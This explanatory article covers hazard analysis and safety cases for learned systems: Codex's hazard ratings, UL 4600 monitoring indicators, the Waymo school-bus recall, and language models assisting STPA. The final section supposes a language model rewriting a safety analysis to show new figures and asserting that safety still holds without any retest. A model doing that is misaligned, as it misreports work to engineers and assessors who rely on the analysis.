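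The layer analysis is harder to maintain because a new network design may have different layers, and the analysis depends on knowing what each layer does. Some of the resulting requirements are general advice, such as balancing trying new actions with repeating successful ones. An assessor would struggle to test whether a team had met that requirement.

Qi and colleagues, who proposed DeepSTPA, judged it comprehensive in finding hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA only partial. They also rated DeepSTPA high in cost, time and difficulty, and ordinary STPA low. They did not have independent analysts try the two methods, or check whether DeepSTPA's additional findings prevented failures.

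### Codex and abilities that were still growing

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach and tested what a model could do before rating its hazards. They developed the framework at OpenAI for Codex, the company's language model for writing computer code. They acknowledged that this order might seem counter-intuitive, but a traditional risk assessment assumes that analysts already know what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody fully knew that about Codex.

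They tested Codex on increasingly complicated requests. It did well when a program had to keep track of two or three related variables, but did poorly with four or more. It solved none of the problems they tried in which several processes run at once and must share data safely. It worked best on single functions and could not turn a high-level description, such as the requirements for an aircraft, into a complete system. An expert had to interpret the results, so the evaluation was slower and less exact than automatic scoring.

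The team then rated each hazard by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and by likelihood, from frequent to improbable. One hazard was that Codex could help people without a state's resources to build weapons or aerospace systems. The possible harm was catastrophic, but the team rated the hazard improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Much depended on that judgement under the framework's rules for catastrophic hazards.

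| Likelihood of a catastrophic hazard | Decision |
|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | Stop operations and correct the problem immediately |
| Remote | Senior management decides whether to accept the risk |
| Improbable | Acceptable after management review |

If a later model raised the likelihood rating of the same harm from "improbable" to "remote", the decision would pass to senior management. If the rating rose again, to "occasional", OpenAI would have to stop operations. The rating would change because the model had improved, even if nobody had changed the product around it.

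Khlaaf and colleagues therefore relied on continuous evaluation of Codex's abilities to keep this hazard in check. They noticed that Codex sometimes suggested small helper functions, a possible early sign that it might eventually write programs with many connected parts. But they didn't set a test score at which the likelihood would rise from "improbable" to "remote", or say how often to repeat the evaluation. Someone still had to decide when a few helper functions had become a dangerous ability. Their findings describe Codex in 2022, so a developer could not reuse the "improbable" rating for a coding model in 2026.

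### Assume the worst

Suppose the warehouse team replaces the robot arm's hand-written controller with one that learns by trial and error, and rewards it for every parcel it delivers. At first the arm carries the parcels. After more training, it might learn to throw them because that is faster. The original analysis covers the arm moving too fast near a worker, but not a thrown parcel hitting someone.

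One way to prepare is to assume the worst plausible ability. The analyst assumes the controller can already throw any parcel as hard as the motors allow, and the team installs a screen strong enough to stop a parcel thrown that hard. Further training can't invalidate this part of the analysis, because the motors limit how hard the arm can throw.

A language model has no comparable physical limit on what it might help someone do, so analysts may disagree widely about which abilities are plausible. Had the Codex team assumed that the model could already help people build weapons, and rated the resulting harm as even occasional, the framework would have required OpenAI to stop operations because of something Codex could not do. Making the same assumption about every model could make them all unacceptable, which would not help a developer decide which ones needed stronger safeguards.

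Analysts who assume a model is highly capable can also miss hazards that come from its weaknesses. Codex sometimes suggested functions that did not exist, and could add further mistakes to code that already contained one. An analyst who thought of Codex as an expert programmer might overlook the risk that a novice would trust a faulty suggestion. A worst-case analysis has to include cases where users overestimate the model's abilities as well as cases where developers underestimate them.

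### Make the hazard conditional on a test

The analyst can instead describe a hazard that applies only if the system has a certain ability. For the robot, the analyst might write that a parcel may strike someone if the controller can release it while the arm is moving fast. After each round of training, the team runs 1,000 simulated deliveries and records how fast the arm is moving when the gripper opens. The team sets a threshold well below a dangerous speed and agrees in advance to put up the screen if the arm exceeds it during any release.

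Codex's weapons hazard had a similar form but no threshold. This approach lets a team match its precautions to what the system can do now, and frontier AI developers have since built re-testing schedules around it. The approach is also easier to justify to a manager than a safeguard against an ability that may never appear.

However, nobody will record the arm's speed when the gripper opens unless someone has thought that the robot might throw objects. A simulation may also leave out the conditions that make throwing worthwhile, such as a worker standing further away than usual.

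Another weakness of tests of language models is that the result can depend on how the tester writes the request. Khlaaf and colleagues found that one word in a request often made the difference between correct and incorrect code. The names of functions, the comments in existing code and the length of the request also mattered. A model that fails a test may therefore succeed when a more skilful user tries, so a failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability than a success is that it has one.

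Tests can also come at the wrong time. An ability might appear during training and cause harm before the next test, especially if the system acts on the world while it learns. A new tool or group of users could make an existing ability dangerous without retraining.

### Put a fixed limit around the learned part

The third approach is to constrain the learned part with a limit that engineers can verify separately. For the warehouse robot, a small module could keep the gripper closed whenever the arm moves faster than 0.25 metres per second. The module has its own speed sensor and a short program that doesn't learn. Engineers test the module thoroughly once, and the learned controller cannot change it.

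The team can then claim in the safety case that the gripper never releases a parcel above that speed. This claim depends on the sensor, the module and the gripper, not on what the controller has learned, so the team can retrain the controller every night without redoing this branch of the argument. It still has to check the branches that rely on the controller's behaviour.

A limit can be too specific. The controller might learn to swing one parcel against another and knock it towards the worker, which the gripper module would not prevent. A physical screen would cover both cases, because it protects the worker from a fast-moving parcel whatever set the parcel in motion. A limit on the hazardous state therefore gives more protection than a limit on one behaviour that leads to it.

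This approach is harder to apply to the insulin controller. Engineers could cap how much insulin the pump delivers in an hour. A fixed cap would prevent the largest overdoses, but not Rismani and colleagues' other hazard, too small a dose. A fixed minimum could cause an overdose in a patient who has not eaten. The safe amount changes with the patient's condition, so a more precise limit would need glucose readings. If those came from the same monitor that the learned controller uses, one faulty sensor could make both the limit and the controller wrong.

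A limit on the sepsis model would be even harder to define, because the model only issues warnings, and the harm comes from what a doctor does or fails to do in response. The hospital could require doctors to continue their usual checks whatever the model predicts, but its safety argument would then depend on busy staff still making those checks after months of reliable warnings.

General-purpose models are the hardest to enclose within verifiable limits. A module can measure a robot arm's speed, but no similar measurement separates harmless text from harmful text. The same code might help an administrator find a weakness in a network or an intruder exploit it. Developers can put verifiable limits on how many requests a user makes or which computers a model can reach. These limits may slow misuse or block one route to it, but they don't determine whether a permitted answer is dangerous once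 someone copies it and uses it elsewhere.

Khlaaf and colleagues considered checking Codex's output with formal verification, which proves mathematically how a program will behave. They judged this unworkable for dynamically typed languages, in which data types are determined only when the program runs. Codex wrote mainly in such languages, including Python. Even a successful proof would show only that a program met its specification, which might describe something harmful.

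Developers often use filters instead of fixed limits. In Rismani and colleagues' text-to-image case, one model screened the prompt and another screened the finished picture. These filters could block innocent requests and let harmful ones through. Such a filter is a learned model too, so when its developers retrain it to block a new kind of picture, they have to check whether it still blocks the old kinds.

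## Can monitoring in use replace analysis beforehand?

Monitoring can't replace analysis, but it can find hazards that analysts failed to imagine. It suits learned components because people can notice that a fleet of cars has started to behave differently without tracing the change through a model's weights. But it finds a hazard only once people are using the system, and a few weeks of use provide very little evidence about rare events.

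### From a claim to an indicator

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020. A developer that follows it must write a safety case but can choose how to design and test the product. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it".

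The standard also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), an SPI compares a measurement from the product in use with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, a particular claim in the safety case is in doubt and the analyst must revisit it. Edge Case Research (2020), which helped produce the standard, listed three questions to answer using SPIs: whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data looks as expected.

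One claim in UL 4600 is that a product perceives its surroundings well enough. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard, explains that a manufacturer must support this claim with at least two figures: how often the product misses a real object and how often it detects one that isn't there.

For the warehouse robot arm, the team might claim that the camera detects at least 999 of every 1,000 hands before they come within 8 cm of the arm. The camera can't count the hands it misses, so the team installs a second, independent camera in a few warehouses. Each week, reviewers check a random sample of 2,000 reaches for late detections. If the camera only just meets the claim, they will find two a week on average. The team raises an alarm if they find six or more. A false alarm would then occur about one week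 in 60, but if the rate of late detections quadrupled, the team would raise an alarm in about four weeks out of five.

One week they count nine late detections. The team immediately lowers the arm's speed limit, which shortens its stopping distance, and re-examines the claim. Seven of the nine happened on the evening shift, but the team had done all its gloved-hand tests in daylight. The analyst adds a loss scenario about dim light, and the team installs lamps and repeats the tests in the evening. The analyst also rechecks the braking module, which relies on the same 8 cm. If the team had only retrained the detector on darker photographs, the safety case would still rest on daylight tests of the old version.

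### How much driving shows that a rare event is rare

Late detections are common enough for the team to measure in a week. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so a fleet may drive tens of millions of miles without one even if its software is not safe enough.

Let *r* be the true number of events per mile, and assume that events happen independently and at a constant rate. The chance of driving *n* miles without an event is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* event-free miles, set this chance to 5 per cent:

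e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the fleet would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without an event, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate means the cars must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles, but it would not prove the cars too dangerous.

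In October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an investigation notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. If a fleet with that mileage received new software every two weeks, it would drive only about four million miles on each release.

| Driving without an event | Time at 2 million miles a week | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
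|---|---|---|
| 4 million miles | 2 weeks (one release) | 75 |
| 52 million miles | 6 months | 5.8 |
| 104 million miles | 1 year | 2.9 |
| 300 million miles | 2.9 years | 1 |

A bound of 75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles (0.75 per million) means that two weeks of driving can't rule out a rate that high, though the actual rate may be lower. Two weeks also wouldn't reliably reveal that a release had made the cars much more dangerous. If an update raised the rate of fatal crashes tenfold, from one to ten per 100 million miles, the fleet would still have a 67 per cent chance (e^(−0.4)) of driving its four million miles without a fatal crash.

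### Whether evidence carries over between releases

With a new release every two weeks, no single version would drive 300 million miles, so the developer could reach that total only by combining the miles from about 75 releases. The combined total supports a claim about the newest version only if that version is no more dangerous than the earlier ones and drives in similar conditions. But the developer is monitoring the fleet partly to find out whether the latest update made the cars more dangerous.

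The assumption is reasonable for some changes. If an update affects only the screen on which passengers choose music, and that screen can't send commands to the driving software, miles driven before the update remain good evidence about crashes. The assumption is much harder to justify after developers retrain a model that detects pedestrians or predicts their movements, because a retrained model can fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly.

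The developer can look for other evidence that the new version is no worse. For example, it can run both versions on recordings of earlier drives and compare them case by case. It can also release the update to a few cars first, which puts fewer people at risk but also collects fewer miles. Or it can measure something more common than crashes, such as hard braking. That produces a result within days, but it assumes that less hard braking means fewer crashes, and a car that no longer detects pedestrians might also brake less.

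### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began driving past such buses after stopping or slowing.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing published by NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features that kept Waymo's cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on before the stop arm had retracted.

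Each function seems reasonable on its own, like the two features behind the Dronology team's boat-launch hazard. The features for priority vehicles were also older than the release that made them dangerous. To find this hazard in advance, an analyst would have had to trace the prediction method to every feature that used its output and ask what each would do near a stopped bus.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Nobody issued a traffic ticket. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate of cars passing school buses and found the cause. Their investigation resembles the response to an SPI, although Waymo's filing mentions no threshold. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 only as a suggested standard, so Waymo may not have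 organised its monitoring as UL 4600 requires.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report. In Atlanta, also on 22 September, a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and then driven round the front of it, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised moving out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it, and it changed other behaviour around school buses. On 2 December, Waymo decided to conduct a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

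Evidence from one software release can be very misleading about the next. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the company says this behaviour appeared only with the August release. A hundred million miles without it would give an upper bound of three events per 100 million miles. But the 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or roughly 14 million miles at NHTSA's weekly figure. That is about 84 per 100 million miles, 28 times the bound, and the true rate was probably higher because some events did not lead to a citation. The earlier miles were good evidence about the old software, but they were driven without the new prediction method.

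### What happened after the update

Violations continued in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a memo of 20 November, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer counted five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November reporting a fix. Some of these could have involved cars that Waymo had not yet updated, but that can't explain later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists incidents on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24.

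In early December, after the update but before most of these incidents, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Such a test can help engineers learn how the software responds to particular lights and stop arms, but it can't reproduce thousands of encounters in traffic.

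The update may still have helped. A November letter from the district cited 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's investigations director (Topka, 2025). The district had been counting since the first week of classes in August, so those 19 happened over about three months. It recorded five more in the eight weeks to mid-January, which is a lower weekly rate, although that period included the winter holidays.

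The incident of 12 January happened differently. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant, a person who advises Waymo's cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

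In STPA's terms, the hazard was the same as in the autumn, a car driving past a bus while children might be crossing, but the loss scenario was different. Even perfectly correcting the fault in the recall might not have prevented this incident, because a person provided the false information. When an indicator shows that cars are passing school buses, the analyst therefore has to return to the claim that the cars stay stopped and examine every way it could fail. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance more than five weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

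Some incidents may also predate the fault that Waymo identified. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. Austin's transport director said that some cars passed a bus without stopping, whereas Waymo's recall concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping.

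In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026). The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential. Without the total and the dates, outsiders can't calculate whether the rate of incidents fell. The update may have reduced the rate even though most incidents came after it, because the period after the update was much longer than the two months between the August release's wide deployment and the update. Still, the later incidents suggest that the update did not solve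 the whole problem.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Eight months without citations is weaker evidence of improvement than it may seem, because few school buses run during the summer holidays and violations near buses without cameras may go unreported. The period also starts after the last citation, so it would contain none whether or not Waymo had improved.

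Counting encounters with school buses would be more informative than counting months or miles. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of these encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If the true figure were 3,000, two weeks without a violation would give an upper bound on the violation rate of 3/6,000, or one in 2,000 encounters, which would still allow one or two violations a week. Fifteen school weeks without a violation would lower the bound to one in 15,000, or about one violation every five weeks.

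The recall query was still open in late November 2026. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, and its preliminary account does not give a probable cause.

### What is known of Waymo's earlier analysis

Waymo's recall filing does not describe any hazard analysis by its engineers before the August release. In December 2025, NHTSA demanded the company's tests and analyses of the behaviour, its criteria for letting a car pass a stopped school bus, and a description of every related design change since March 2020. The demand does not show what Waymo had done.

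Waymo's analysts might not have considered that the two functions could interact. Or they might have identified the hazard but relied on a test that failed to reproduce it, or judged the risk acceptable. Each possibility would call for a different improvement. The case therefore can't show whether a better analysis would have found the fault before the release.

### Whether to keep operating during an investigation

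Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update, and the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had better software. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said its recent fixes were sufficient.

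Waymo argued in its defence that its cars were safer than human drivers. It claimed five times fewer injury crashes and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). If those figures are right, suspending the service might have moved some passengers into more dangerous cars. UL 4600 permits such an argument. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, the standard defines "safe" in terms of the product's overall risk, and the developer's own safety case determines how much risk is acceptable.

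But a good overall average doesn't show that the cars are safe near school buses, just as a higher test score doesn't show that the robot arm's detector has stopped missing gloved hands. Waymo's chief safety officer was also confident that the cars outperformed people around school buses. Austin's figures can't show whether that is true, because nobody published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and other vehicles had each encountered. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, including 24 to Waymo. Police pointed out that about 98 per cent of drivers who received one violation did not receive a second. A fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, so it has more chances to offend again. But a driver who gets a ticket may become more careful at once, whereas every car in the fleet can repeat the same mistake until the company corrects the software.

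Waymo was more cautious about freeways in 2026. After problems around construction zones, its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the causes (NHTSA recall filing, 2026). Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred them from its freeways after robotaxis repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo halted freeway service across the US and announced another recall, over closed freeway lanes. It was still developing a remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). A restriction protects people while engineers work on a fix, but they still need good evidence that the fix works before they lift the restriction.

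### When the first event is too late

Monitoring is most clearly useful when failures are frequent and usually harmless. Waymo's cars drove past school buses many times without hitting a child, so the company had repeated chances to detect and correct the behaviour. It was still dangerous, because in Austin one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Some hazards give no chance to learn from monitoring before serious harm occurs. Investigators could learn from the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, but it had already killed people, and the investigation did not prevent the second crash. For a nuclear plant or a chemical works, even one event may be unacceptable, and decades without one may provide little evidence about whether the risk is as low as once in 10,000 years.

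Engineers can monitor warning signs of a disaster, such as a valve that closes more slowly each month, but they need an analysis to know which signs matter. An SPI also needs a claim in the safety case, so a hazard that nobody imagined will have no SPI. Broader monitoring can fill part of this gap if someone investigates complaints, unusual stops and other surprises. In the school-bus case, much of the evidence came from outside the company, through bus cameras and a news report.

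How much a team can leave to monitoring therefore depends on how much harm the first few failures would do. The robot arm's team can learn from late detections every week, because most of them end with the arm stopping in time. But it should test on a bench whether the brakes hold during a power cut, because the first failure in a warehouse could crush someone's hand.

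## What does repeated analysis cost, and can language models do part of it?

In published accounts, a first analysis takes anywhere from a day or two of one person's time to several months of part-time work. Figures for updating an analysis are much harder to find. Language models can list candidate hazards in minutes, which could reduce the time needed, but someone still has to check the lists and look for hazards the models missed.

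### Google's pilot

In 2021 Google published a pilot study by Falzone and Thomas that applied STPA to the reliability of its services. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects, and that doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The pilot took two person-months if each engineer worked on it one day a week, or five if each worked on it half-time.

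The claim about the four incidents is a judgement made in hindsight, and anyone who knows about an outage also knows where to look. To prevent an outage, the engineers would have had to find the defect beforehand, convince the responsible team that it mattered, and get a fix into service in time. A stronger test would compare later outages in systems that engineers had analysed with those in similar systems they hadn't.

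Google engineers describe an example of this difficulty in an article for USENIX, a computing association. One of Google's programs reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the program received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage, so it calculated a quota that was far too low. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no alert about the pending change, and the reduction caused a significant outage.

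In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was cutting the quota below what the service needed, and the cause was bad feedback. The engineers write that this scenario "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the program, but they don't say whether that was before or after the outage. If it was after, they already knew the answer from the outage.

The pilot also dealt with outages, and Google can estimate the cost of four outages and compare it with the engineers' time. A manufacturer of robot arms has to prevent injuries instead, and may have to spend many more hours preparing the analysis for an outside assessor.

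### Other figures for effort

Google's engineers say in the same article that they have since analysed some of the company's most complex systems, which took "engineer-weeks of work per analysis". They found hundreds of scenarios, with a wide range of possible impacts. They dealt with some through quick fixes and others through the company's regular planning.

*STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes a much lighter analysis at Google, of a programme that selects training material on generative AI for the company's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months. They found, for example, that the programme needed stronger support from senior managers. The table compares these figures with those from the drone and image-model projects.

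| Analysis | Reported effort | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Image models (Rismani and colleagues) | 10 to 12 hours each | One part of a system, not counting time spent gathering information |
| Dronology, before a public demonstration | About 15 person-hours | A brainstorming session that listed 66 hazards |
| Google's training programme | About 50 person-hours | An organisation's work, "not exhaustive" |
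| Dronology, preliminary analysis | About 80 person-hours | A new drone system |
| Google's complex systems | Engineer-weeks | One large software system |
| Google's 2021 pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Service reliability |

Much of the variation is probably because the analysts chose to stop at different points. Ram and Holthaus accepted an incomplete analysis to keep the effort low, whereas Klein, in *STPA for Software Workshop*, aims for "a comprehensive list of possible outage scenarios". The figures also leave out training. Google began teaching STPA in 2021 with a class of 40 employees, and later developed its own course because it wanted more in-house experts.

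None of the six figures measures the effort of revising an existing analysis after a change, which is what a team with short sprints most needs to know. If the robot arm's first analysis takes 50 hours and the team works in two-week sprints, repeating the whole analysis every sprint would take 1,300 hours a year, or most of one person's working time. If each update took a tenth as long, the total would be 130 hours. Ram and Holthaus expected to reuse their control structure to model future changes, such as adding volunteers, but they did not report how much time this saved.

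### What language models get right

The first experiments used models that are now several generations old. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) was an early case study of STPA with ChatGPT. In the same year, Diemert and Weber found that 64 per cent of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites that figure, but also cites findings that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA, and that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid when researchers tested four leading models on HAZOP.

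*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports much better results from a later experiment. Researchers gave a language model a diagram of the control structure, a list of losses and hazards, and some worked examples, then asked it for 50 loss scenarios. They shuffled the output and gave it to reviewers who knew STPA. The reviewers rated 49 scenarios correct and useful, and one correct but useless.

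The model had an easier task than an analyst starting from nothing, because people had already drawn the control structure. The sample of 50 scenarios is also small. With none incorrect, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 6 per cent (3/50), if errors are independent.

More importantly, a rate of 98 per cent describes only what the model wrote. Suppose the robot arm has 40 important loss scenarios, and a model writes 50, of which 49 are correct and useful. Many of the 49 may be variations on the same few ideas, so that together they cover only 30 of the 40. Reviewers would still give the list 98 per cent, although it omits a quarter of the important scenarios.

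Researchers can't easily measure what a model missed, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. Siddique argues that no one can verify before a system is in use that an analysis has found every dangerous failure. Five experienced engineers would also draw five different fault trees for the same system. So when a model's list differs from one made by human analysts, the mistake could be in either list.

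Models also make mistakes that are easy to overlook. *SAFARI* (2026) tests them on hazard analysis and risk assessment for cars. The models often identified the main malfunction but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery road, poor visibility or nearby traffic. For the robot arm, the same mistake would be to write "the controller commands a full-speed move" without adding that a hand is within reach.

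The models also frequently misjudged how well a driver could avoid or limit the harm. ISO 26262 combines this rating with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to set a safety level from A to D. In the most severe and most common situations, overrating the driver's control by one step lowers the level from D to C. Level C has less strict development rules, so one plausible but wrong rating can weaken much of the work that follows.

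### Which steps suit automation

STPA's third step is repetitive because the analyst has to consider every command in several ways. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used language models to check whether each command could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. It found the models effective at exploring problems systematically. People then decided whether to change the design.

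Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, went further by having ordinary code, rather than the model, generate the checklist. The model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The code then creates four slots for every command, one for each way it could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip one. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

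But the tool creates slots only for commands in the control structure. Suppose the robot arm's control structure contains six commands but omits the technician who switches off the camera to clean it. The tool fills the 24 slots for those commands and the table looks complete, but nobody has considered what happens if the controller keeps moving the arm while the camera is off.

Choosing the system's boundary and drawing its control structure are poor steps to hand over to a language model, because documents are often wrong about how a system works. Google's engineers write that software diagrams at their scale are almost always incomplete or out of date, and that even mature software can behave in undocumented ways. A model that reads only the documents will repeat their omissions, which a person could find by visiting the warehouse and asking the technician.

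A better use for a language model is to find passages that a change has made out of date. When the robot arm's speed limit rises from 0.25 to 0.5 metres per second, a text search finds the old figure. A language model could also find a sentence such as "a blow at handover speed causes no more than a bruise", which depends on the figure without mentioning it. A false alarm takes someone a minute to check. The model's search can supplement traceability links but can't replace them, because the model may miss a passage too.

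Rerunning the whole analysis with a model and comparing the two versions is less straightforward. Tetteh and colleagues' tool at first reported total disagreement between two analyses that differed only in what they called the same controllers. They then matched items by shared words, but matching by meaning raised the share of items matched by 43 to 61 percentage points. A team comparing this sprint's generated analysis with the last one therefore needs to distinguish new hazards from old ones that have been reworded.

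The result also depends on which model the team uses. Tetteh and colleagues used their tool to analyse itself and counted how many of its eight governance principles, such as keeping a log of every model call, appeared in the results. A pair of Claude models found all eight, while a weaker pair found only three. If a team switches to a cheaper model between sprints, some hazards could disappear from the analysis even if the robot arm hasn't changed. The tool records the model, its settings and a fingerprint of the system description for every run, so an engineer can at least tell whether any of these has changed.

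### How a draft can narrow the search

Siddique worries less about errors in a model's list of hazards than about how the list affects the analyst who reads it. The list suggests which kinds of hazard belong in the analysis, so the analyst finds it harder to think of other kinds. Checking the list also takes time the analyst could have spent looking for new hazards. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking. An analyst who thinks of a hazard that isn't on the list may doubt it and leave it out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis.

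Siddique theorizes that each effect reduces what remains after the others. Suppose the robot arm has 100 hazards. An analyst working alone would find 70 and a model would find 50, and whether one finds a hazard has no bearing on whether the other does. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 85. Suppose instead that the analyst reads the model's list first, and each of the four effects removes a tenth of what the analyst would otherwise find. The analyst then finds only about 46 (70 × 0.9^4), and the combined list has 73. With a weaker model that finds 30 hazards, the combined list has 62, fewer than the 70 the analyst would find alone.

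These numbers are invented, and Siddique offers a theory, not an experiment with safety analysts. But the general concern has some support from a field experiment that Siddique cites. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants and found that AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants aren't safety engineers, but hazard analysts also have to notice when a question is beyond the model's abilities.

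The simplest precaution is for the analyst to work alone first and then ask the model to look for gaps. In a sprint, this could mean spending half an hour analysing the new shelf behind the worker before opening the generated list. Siddique also suggests having people and the model work independently until a lead analyst combines their findings, or limiting the model to formatting, filling in templates and checking cross-references. A team that updates last month's analysis faces a similar problem even without AI, because reading the old document also influences where the analyst looks.

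### Generated safety arguments

Safety cases are attractive to automate because they can be very long. One for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) responded to growing interest in having AI write such documents by asking whether there was "any science behind the buzz".

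Their report cautioned against this use of language models, which the software-testing company Parasoft calls "technology that generates natural-sounding text". An argument can read well and still be wrong. For example, a model might cite daylight tests of the robot arm with gloved hands as proof that the camera is reliable on the evening shift.

Parasoft replied that language models are useful for drafting compliance documents if developers restrict them to verifiable sources. The company sells tools for producing compliance evidence, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its restriction would help prevent invented test results, but not the mistake about daylight, which was a wrong inference from a real source.

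Others would use the models to criticise safety cases. A presentation to the Software Certification Consortium (2025) pointed out that safety cases can be large, informal and prone to errors, and that language models make it inexpensive to analyse informal arguments. This use is safer because a person can reject a mistaken criticism, but a lack of objections from the model is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

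Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, argued that AI doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, because people also find it hard to write good safety cases. He expected that engineers must justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it. He also distinguished between people who produce a good safety case despite their struggle and people who produce one because of it. Automation saves effort if the struggle is only tedious, but if engineers come to understand the system by struggling with the argument, automation may remove that understanding as well.

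### When the text is newer than the thinking

Before language models, an old date on an analysis was some sign that it might no longer match the system. A model can now rewrite the document after every sprint. When the robot arm gets its heavier gripper, the model can change "8 kg" to "10 kg" throughout and add that the stopping distance remains acceptable, even though nobody has repeated the braking test. An assessor who checks only that the analysis has the right version number would find nothing wrong.

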